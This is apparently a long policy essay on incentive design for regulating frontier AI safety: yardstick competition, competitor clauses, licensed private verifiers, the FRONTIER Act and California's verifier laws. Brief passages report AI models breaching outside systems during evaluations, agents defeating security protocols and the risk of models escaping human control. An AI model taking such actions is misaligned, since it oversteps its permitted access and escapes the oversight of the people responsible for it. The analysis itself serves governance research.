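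The regulator still does not know why C spent 30, because the cost figures would look the same whether C was wasteful or had a harder task. If C was wasteful, a loss of 18 is the right incentive. If its task was harder, the scheme punishes it for something it cannot change and may drive it out of the market. Shleifer insisted that the regulator must be prepared to let inefficient companies go bankrupt, because a company that expects a rescue has little reason to cut costs. It is hard for a regulator to commit to that when the company might be blameless.

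Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, models a company's costs as having one part that the whole industry shares and another that is its own. Comparing companies can reveal the shared part but not the company's own. A company regulated alone can blame high costs on conditions across the industry. With two companies, the regulator can promise a bonus to one that performs well while the other performs as if conditions were bad. If conditions are in fact good, neither company wants to be outperformed, so both perform well and the regulator pays no bonus. The bonus has to be small enough that a company facing truly bad conditions does not strain to win it.

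The state of safety research is one such shared condition. A developer that claimed its classifiers were expensive to run would be hard to believe if its rivals ran similar ones cheaply. Comparison reduces the rent the regulator pays, which gives it less reason to ask too little of high-cost companies, and Tangerås finds that the best contracts under comparison call for more effort and higher quality. Comparison doesn't reveal costs specific to one company, so the regulator still needs a menu of contracts or an audit for those.

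### Correcting for differences the regulator can see

If C's task is visibly harder, the regulator can adjust for that before comparing. Suppose C's model can operate users' computers while the others only answer questions, and the regulator has good evidence that protecting this feature adds 16 to C's cost. The regulator subtracts 16 from C's cost, compares the resulting costs of 10, 14 and 14, and then adds 16 back to C's allowance. The allowances become 14, 12 and 28, and C now loses 2 instead of 18.

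With many companies, a regulator could estimate the 16 by regressing costs on the features of each company's products. But here there are only three developers and only C has the feature, so the regression attributes the whole gap between C's costs and the others' to that feature. C's estimated extra cost is then 30 − 12 = 18, its allowance is 30, and it gets back whatever it spent. The correction therefore puts C, the one company the regulator was unsure about, on a cost-plus contract instead of a yardstick.

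A developer may also be able to choose the feature that the regulator corrects for. If the regulator grants a larger allowance to companies whose models operate computers, some will add that function to get it. Corrections work best for conditions outside a company's control, such as local wages.

### What happened in American hospitals

The US government has used a yardstick of this kind on a large scale. Medicare, its health insurance for older people, used to reimburse hospitals for their reasonable charges. In 1983 it switched to a flat rate for each admission, based on the national average cost for the patient's diagnostic group. Medicare adjusts the rate for local wages and for whether the hospital is urban or rural. A hospital keeps what it saves, and as hospitals' costs fall, the rates fall too, so taxpayers share the savings.

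According to the studies Tangerås cites, the average Medicare patient's stay was a quarter shorter in 1985 than in 1980, and patients did not seem to leave hospital sicker than before. The comparison starts three years before the reform, so the reform may not explain the whole drop. In 2000 the government extended flat rates to outpatients.

Because the flat rate rewards only savings, critics feared that hospitals would discharge patients too early. A 1991 review of the research found little direct evidence that quality had fallen, which is reassuring but doesn't show that quality held up. *Effects of Competition Under Prospective Payment on Hospital Costs*, a study of California hospitals in 1983 and 1993, describes another danger. Hospitals that use the profit on easy cases to pay for the sickest patients may lose the easy cases to rivals that spend the money on amenities instead.

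Both problems would be worse in AI. A developer that skimps on testing has low costs, so unless someone checks that it reached the required safety level, a regulator using the yardstick would count it as efficient and lower every other developer's allowance to match. A flat allowance per model would also make the most dangerous models the least profitable to test properly, because they need the most testing.

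### Few developers and unlike models

Medicare compares thousands of hospitals that treat the same illnesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) publicly grades the safety practices of nine developers, only five of which had published a safety framework.

With so few developers, one company's cost can shift the average a lot. In the example, C's cost accounts for 15 of A's allowance of 22. If A had ten rivals, nine with costs of 12 and one with a cost of 30, its allowance would be 13.8. Medicare's national average includes each hospital's own costs, which hardly matters among thousands of hospitals. But if a regulator averaged the costs of all three developers, each could raise its own allowance by a third of any amount it exaggerated.

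The products also differ. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, a French developer, came last in the index and told the news agency AFP that the grading did not suit its way of developing models. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Because a developer can't monitor conversations on other people's computers, classifiers like Anthropic's would not protect such models. Mistral's complaint could be an excuse or a fair description of a harder task, so the regulator again can't tell why C spent 30.

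Comparing developers also hides any problem that affects them all equally. If hackers get better and every developer's test score drops by 10 points, a regulator that looks only at the differences between scores will not penalise anyone. That is fair to the companies, since none of them caused the drop, but the public is less safe. Comparison also won't reveal the error if all the developers use a test that overstates safety by 10 points.

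Events in the summer of 2026 gave some reason to worry that developers could share the same weaknesses. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real-world systems during evaluations. These incidents don't prove that the two companies' test set-ups shared a flaw. But a regulator comparing only these two on containment would have had no company with sound containment to use as a benchmark.

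### Collusion

Suppose A, B and C agree to each add 10 to the costs they report. The regulator sees 20, 24 and 40 and grants allowances of 32, 30 and 22. Every allowance has risen by 10, although no company has spent more.

Such an agreement needs very little policing. A developer that broke it and reported honestly would receive the same allowance, so the design that removes the incentive to lie also gives it no reason to stop lying. Three companies might not need to meet, because each can see that it loses nothing by lying to help the others and gains if they do the same.

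The regulator can undermine the agreement with a bonus of the kind Tangerås describes, which gives each company a reason to report a lower figure than its rivals. Checking the accounts also helps, because a developer that must actually spend the extra 10 would rather break the agreement and keep the money.

Competition law is another defence, but it can also hinder cooperation that makes models safer. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) discusses an agreement among developers to stop work on a type of model once it shows dangerous capabilities. A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation of US antitrust law. He argues that legal uncertainty deters companies even from collaborations that would probably survive in court. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models already on the market when they tested each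 other's models in 2025.

Felstead wants Congress to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent and time-limited process. He also suggests an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on the existing US exemption for cybersecurity threats. A regulator that judged developers against one another would want the exemption to cover incidents and test methods, but not the costs that companies intend to report.

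### Best practice and public grades

California's SB 53 already involves some comparison between developers. It requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Unlike in Shleifer's scheme, the companies being compared also help to form the consensus. A developer that adopts an expensive safeguard may turn it into a best practice that it then has to maintain. If no developer adopts the safeguard, none will be judged to fall short of best practice for lacking it.

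Public grades avoid this by using a fixed standard. For the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts graded the companies against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral scored 0.33. Grading on a curve would have given Anthropic an A. No company scored higher than a D+ on preparing for existential risks.

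The institute bases its grades mainly on what companies publish, and because it cannot verify their claims, it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It acknowledges that relying on disclosure makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety from one that merely discloses little. Four of the nine companies, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer its survey. A company can also move up or down without changing its conduct, because this edition added indicators for military use and for major safety incidents.

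The index would therefore be a poor basis for fines or allowances. It doesn't include costs, and because the experts' individual grades and weights are confidential, a company can't work out how much a particular improvement would raise its score. The index is more useful for helping a regulator decide which companies to examine, such as those with no published framework.

### Weakening safeguards because a rival has weaker ones

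*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks had written comparisons with their rivals into those frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Meta's framework of February 2025 counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this test would exclude both models if two companies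 released equally dangerous ones.

OpenAI set out the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, it said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that this had happened and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

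There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, blocking the same request on another may achieve little, and it puts the careful company at a disadvantage.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish the facts this argument depends on. The company would have to know what its rival's model can do, but developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them. The company would also have to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and rivals keep some of these confidential. Developers therefore lack information about one another, much as the regulator lacks information about them, and the company making the judgement saves money if it underestimates its rival's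 safeguards.

The last step is to show that total risk would hardly change. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Other risks grow with the number of models or users. If an unprotected chatbot harms some of the vulnerable people who talk to it, a second one will harm more people. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%.

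Even accurate judgements could together allow a large increase in risk. If six developers in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk as small, the total rises by 34%. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster decline, in which one careless company sets the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers have safeguards at levels 10, 8 and 4, and each may drop to one level above its weakest rival. The first two can drop to 5. If the third then drops to 2, the other two can drop to 3, and the rule never requires the third to improve. Shleifer's yardstick has the opposite effect, because a company's target gets harder when its rivals do better.

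European transport regulation shows how to compare companies without letting standards fall. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as the state of the art, so an operator can't cite a competitor's accidents to justify lowering its own standards. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule and add a fixed minimum standard, in case the whole industry is unsafe.

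The frameworks have since moved further in the direction that worried GovAI. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. One of its reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report is a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

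A company with a clause that permits weaker safeguards won't necessarily use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It was also rewriting the framework that contains its competitor clause. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially. That would replace the comparison between rivals with a common minimum standard, though someone would still have to verify the proof.

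### Comparing a developer with its own past

If no rival is similar enough, a regulator can compare a developer with its own past record. This avoids the problem of comparing unlike products but brings back the ratchet effect, which was also a problem with the menu.

Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on a safeguard and could permanently cut this to $14 million through a one-time effort that it considers equivalent to an $8 million cost. If its allowance each year equals its cost the previous year, it keeps the $6 million saving only in the first year, because its allowance then falls to $14 million. The effort would leave the developer $2 million worse off, so it continues to spend $20 million a year, even though the saving would have paid for the effort in less than a year and a half.

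Safety results can suffer in the same way. If this year's refusal rate for dangerous requests becomes next year's minimum, a developer that could reach 99.5% when the law requires 98% has a reason to stop at 98%. Its next model may be harder to protect but would still have to meet the 99.5% rate.

The usual remedy is to fix the allowance for several years. With a two-year freeze, the developer in the example keeps 12 and makes the effort. But a saving made just before a review earns much less than one made just after it, so companies wait until after the review. The regulator can avoid this by lowering the allowance gradually. If it closes half the remaining gap each year, the developer keeps 6, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, for a total that also approaches 12 no matter when it makes the saving.

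Long freezes suit industries that change slowly. If a regulator had frozen relief for Anthropic's classifiers in January 2025, the relief would have far exceeded their cost a year later. A shorter freeze limits this excess but also weakens the developer's incentive to find savings. Either way, as with the menu, the developer has to trust the regulator to keep to the terms.

Comparison with other companies removes the ratchet more directly, since a developer's own results don't affect its target. But when there are only a few companies, a developer can still tighten its own target by helping a rival. Suppose A explains its methods to C, whose cost falls from $30 million to $12 million. A's allowance then drops from $22 million to $13 million, so sharing its methods has cost it $9 million. Anthropic published the techniques that made its classifiers cheap, and under a strict yardstick it would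 have had a reason to keep them secret. The regulator could pay developers for methods that others adopt, or keep A's allowance at $22 million for a few years after it publishes. Either way, the regulator would have to work out which of C's savings came from A.

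## The case for licensed private verifiers

Menus and yardsticks both require the regulator to use cost figures that companies understand better than it does. Under a third proposal, the government decides what result it wants, such as a model that cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, and licenses private bodies to find ways of checking for it. Developers must hire one of these bodies, and the bodies compete for their business. If the scheme works, developers and verifiers look for the cheapest way to reach the result, and the regulator doesn't need to know what it costs.

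Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first proposed licensed private verifiers in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. Clark now works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. The latest version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026), argues that current approaches to regulating AI have two failings. The first is a technical deficit, in that legislatures and agencies cannot turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough. Governments therefore leave the details to companies or industry standards bodies. This creates a democratic deficit, because engineers there make moral and political choices for which voters cannot hold them to account. One of the paper's examples is a 2021 report on bias from the International Organization for Standardization, which offers statistical measures for a harm that courts and legislatures otherwise handle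 through discrimination law.

Proponents of licensed private verifiers argue that hiring more engineers into government would not be enough. Agencies struggle to recruit them, and public bodies rarely take the financial risks of inventing new technology. In a market for verification, engineers who build safety tests inside AI companies could leave and sell better ones, and investors could fund several competing methods at once.

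### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards. An expert group then decides which companies get a licence. It might start with a general principle, for instance that a verifier's methods must justify high confidence that the best available attacks will not make a model more useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. The experts judge each applicant against this principle, and as they re-examine the licensed companies, they make it more specific or add numerical thresholds.

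Each developer chooses a verifier, pays its fees and can switch to another. The verifier's contract with the developer and its authority from the government can allow it to impose requirements and collect fines. The government keeps testing the results, and if a verifier falls short, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Verifiers are meant to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they demand, because the licence fixes that. Suppose one verifier needs $20 million of a developer's money and staff time to establish that a model meets the standard, and a rival that has automated most of its test attacks needs $12 million. Developers move to the rival, and the first verifier must improve or lose its clients. Each developer that switches saves $8 million, although the regulator may never have seen either cost figure. Under yardstick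 regulation, it would have had to collect and check both.

A verifier could also work in many countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven verifiers of facial recognition systems, some auditing the training data, some running statistical tests on the results, and one using panels of ordinary people. Each country licenses the verifiers whose methods it trusts. A company that picks a widely accepted verifier can enter several markets through one verification process, and the governments don't have to agree on a common rule.

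China's record suggests that governments can write technical rules quickly. After its 2023 measures on generative AI, a national standards committee required developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that China moved fast and produced fairly concrete requirements, but note that nobody yet knows how these affect the quality and cost of the systems. Developers can also easily prepare for published thresholds and question types. A verifier whose licence depends on keeping up with new attacks has more reason to change its tests.

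The small number of frontier developers is a more serious difficulty. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of verifiers. They also argue that governments would find it easier to supervise five or ten verifiers than a thousand AI companies, but there are far fewer than a thousand frontier developers. If six developers shared three verifiers, the government would supervise three bodies instead of six, a small reduction in work in exchange for losing its direct view of the developers. Each verifier would have two clients and might lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping market shares and making it cheap to switch verifiers. Cheap switching keeps fees down, but it also makes it easier for a developer to leave a verifier it finds too strict.

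Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would have to supervise the verifiers. Verifiers might collude with the companies that hire them, though competitors would have a reason to expose them. The scheme also fails if the government is unwilling to revoke licences. As a warning of what happens when a government relies on private evaluators without supervising them, Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

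### Opting in for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public body licenses private verifiers, which publish safety standards and audit the developers that sign up. Certified developers are protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, but lose this protection if they act recklessly or deceitfully. A verifier can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the public body can revoke the licence of a verifier that ignores violations.

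Ball distrusts lawsuits as a way of setting safety standards. Courts decide case by case, after harm has occurred, what a developer should have done, and judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI. Under his plan, a developer knows in advance which standard it has to meet, and specialists keep that standard up to date. Fathom's plan, which reached California's legislature as SB 813, offered developers a similar exchange.

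Both plans are in effect menus, since a developer chooses between certification with legal protection and no certification with full liability. They share a weakness with Fryer's two tracks, which is that a company that could not pay for a catastrophe gains little from protection against lawsuits. The developer in that example expected to pay only $20 million, so it would spend at most that much on fees and extra safeguards to be certified, even though removing the danger would be worth $200 million to the public. Such a developer therefore has too little reason to seek certification, or would seek it only from a verifier whose standards are cheap to meet.

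Under a mandate like Hadfield and Clark's, developers must use a verifier regardless of how much they value legal protection. But a voluntary scheme lets new verifiers start with a few willing clients and develop their methods before every developer needs them at once.

### Which rewards keep verifiers vigilant

A government also cannot directly observe how diligently a verifier works. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government might reward that diligence in a regulatory market. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people or organisations copy those that earn more. In the model, AI companies choose between taking precautions and skipping them to get ahead in a race, and private regulators choose whether to invest in high-quality evaluation. Companies can learn to adapt to how closely their regulator scrutinises them.

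Bova and his co-authors model two ways for the government to reward regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. They conclude that bounties can fail badly and that governments could easily choose them by mistake. Under a bounty, if companies behave well whenever they face a vigilant regulator, that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Vigilant incentives avoid this problem and give regulators a reason to look for better methods.

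To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful evaluation costs a verifier $3 million more than a careless one and detects unsafe conduct 80% of the time instead of 20%. The reward is $10 million under either scheme, and for now the government discovers every miss. The table shows the verifier's expected earnings in millions of dollars, after subtracting the extra cost of care.

| Company's conduct | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
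|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Always safe | −3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Safe only if the verifier is careful | −3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The last row matters most. Under a bounty, a careful verifier makes this company behave and loses $3 million, while a careless one lets it misbehave and still catches it one time in five. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful verifier earns more than the careless one. When companies are always safe, careless verifiers earn more under both schemes, but only until a company notices the carelessness and takes advantage of it.

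The government still has to do some checking itself. If it discovers a miss with probability *m*, a careless verifier facing the adaptable company earns 10 − 8*m* million dollars, compared with 7 million for a careful one. The careful verifier earns more only if *m* is above 37.5%. Doubling the reward to $20 million lowers that threshold to 18.75%, so a government that finds misses hard to detect can compensate by paying verifiers more.

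In most proposals, however, developers pay the verifiers, and the government's leverage is that it can revoke their licences. This threat is only as strong as the profits a verifier would lose. If a verifier can save $3 million a year by cutting corners and its licence is worth $30 million in future profits, the threat will deter it as long as the government catches carelessness more than 10% of the time. If competition has reduced the licence's value to $6 million, the government has to catch carelessness more than half the time. Below $3 million, even certain detection would not be enough. Competition lowers the price of verification, but it also weakens this penalty. A government could keep licences valuable by limiting their number or setting minimum fees, but developers would then pay more.

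These results are theoretical, and they assume that the government can tell when a verifier has failed to catch a dangerous model. If the model has not yet hurt anyone, that may be as hard as the original evaluation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, sets out a detailed version of this design. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license independent verification organisations (IVOs).

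The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sets heavier duties for two groups according to their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
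| Outside check | Compliance audit every year | The same audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
| Who checks | A competent third party | For the adequacy assessment, a licensed IVO |

Anthropic probably belongs in the higher group, since its estimated spending on training, research and internal use in half of 2026 was more than half the amount required. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover those developers.

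The annual compliance auditor gets access to the developer's records, staff and systems. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and describes any important departures from its framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The IVO's adequacy assessment also covers models used only inside the company. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework and practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property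 damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model evading control.

This standard is weaker than it appears because a model can meet it without worthwhile safeguards. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $60 billion, and a $5 billion safeguard would cut that loss to $10 billion. The safeguard is worth having, but the model meets the definition without it because its benefits already exceed the loss. The standard also allows a more useful model to carry more risk. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which could correct some of these problems.

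#### Licensing and reports

To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will propose and follow up corrections, and how it will keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

Licensing verifiers based on their plans departs from Hadfield and Clark's preference for judging them by their outcomes, but for catastrophes there is little choice. A government can count car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare to compare verifiers that way. If a poor verifier's clients had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a good one's had 0.1%, the poor verifier would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99% for the good one. A clean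 record is therefore almost no help in telling which verifier is better, so someone has to judge their methods.

The IVO sends each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot press for changes to the finished report before the government sees it. The developer and the IVO may still talk while the IVO is writing the report. The official who signs it must certify that it is accurate and leaves out nothing material.

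Under section 5, recommendations for correction start a short timetable:

- Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about each recommendation.
- The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with the IVO's opinion.

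Section 5 requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but not to adopt them. The Under Secretary's regulations must include provisions on when correction becomes mandatory, and much depends on how those are written. In the meantime, the government would see any refusal together with the IVO's opinion.

If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding.

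#### Choosing, paying and losing a verifier

The developer chooses its own IVO. The bill forbids paying compliance auditors fees that depend on the result, but section 5 has no such rule for IVOs, even though an IVO's finding that safeguards are inadequate could harm the company far more than an auditor's finding. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, and could use them to close this gap.

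The main threat to a careless independent verification organisation (IVO) would be losing its licence, because lawsuits would put little pressure on it. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

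The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO submitted a materially misleading plan, departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, is no longer independent, or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if the models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out.

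This comes close to the vigilant incentive in Bova's model. The IVO keeps its income unless the government finds that it missed something, and a warning that the developer ignored does not count against it. An IVO could not protect itself by warning vaguely about everything, because it must also have recommended a remedy that would have worked. If it demanded every conceivable safeguard, it would risk losing clients to a less demanding IVO.

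The rule works only if the government finds out about failures before they become disasters. The bill lets the Under Secretary look for them by ordering an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. In the earlier example, the government had to discover more than 37.5% of misses. But the bill sets no minimum number of extra assessments, so a government that wanted to save money could let the probability of discovery fall well below that level.

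Revocation would also be disruptive if there were few IVOs. With only three, revoking one licence would send that IVO's clients to the other two, which might not have enough staff to take them. An IVO could therefore reasonably doubt that the government would revoke its licence. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

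#### After the November elections

As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which will change the House majority. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

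The biggest change is that the reworked bill would reportedly override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so California could demand more of its developers. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The reworked version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

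### California's verifiers

California already has private verification in law, though in a weaker form. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for IVOs, which assess models for safety and risk. The FRONTIER Act similarly divides the work between compliance auditors and IVOs.

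California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued later the same month, describes the new framework as certifying organisations with enough technical expertise to review models and recommend ways to reduce the risks they find. Designation gives an organisation official standing, but SB 813 appears not to require developers to hire a designated organisation, since the governor's office listed mandatory third-party oversight among its new proposals in November.

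Liability protection was central to the original plan, but Newsom does not mention it in his summaries of the law he signed. Without it, a developer has less reason to volunteer. A favourable assessment from an IVO might still help the developer show in court that it had taken reasonable care, or reassure customers and insurers, but a developer that expected a bad assessment would have no reason to ask for one.

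The executive order came after reports that people had tried to use AI to create biological weapons and that AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols. It directed state agencies to speed up both laws and convened four experts to recommend further ones: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Hadfield, who was advising on a version of her own proposal.

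The report that followed in November would make voluntary verification mandatory. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a role for verifiers much like the one in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order a model shut down immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control.

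The proposals differ from a pure regulatory market in who picks the verifier. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the group wants the state to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also asks the state to consider assigning evaluations to verifiers instead of letting AI companies hire them. The month before, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

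If the state assigned verifiers to developers, a verifier would no longer lose clients by being strict, but it would also no longer gain them by being cheaper or quicker. The state would have to reward good methods itself, for example by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings another team has reproduced. That would require more technical judgement from the government than a market would, and Hadfield and Clark wanted a market because governments are short of such judgement.

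The group would also fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. If developers still choose how much verification to buy, the surcharge would make each extra test slightly more expensive and could lead them to buy less. A flat charge on each developer would raise the same money without that effect.

These recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

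## The case for deep audits of the whole company

Even a government-licensed verifier depends on what the developer lets it see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat this lack of evidence as the main obstacle to trusting AI companies. Making companies publish more would not be enough, because many of the facts that bear on safety are secret, often for good reasons, and take an expert to interpret. They propose that independent auditors get deep access to non-public information, keep it confidential, and publish conclusions that people without such access can rely on. The auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

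Such an audit addresses hidden action because the auditors examine what the company did instead of inferring it from results. It can also reveal dangers the company missed. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American governments' AI institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Nearly fifty people wrote the proposal, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and would get more work if companies adopted it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the lead author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in 2024 and has founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits.

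### Why the audit covers the company and not only the model

An auditor can be right about a company's main chatbot and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that someone examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways it happens.

An audit can fall short by covering only the most visible system. A developer has many versions of its models, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can also overlook later changes. If the company keeps the same model but relaxes a filter or lets the model use a new tool, the audited system is no longer the one people use.

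The third error is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still help with it when a program splits the work into many small steps. The last error concerns security. A company may guard its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on poorly protected servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

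Auditors need to examine a company's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run or an internal system that the company did not disclose. Knowing who wrote a safety document and what pressure they were under helps auditors decide how much to trust it.

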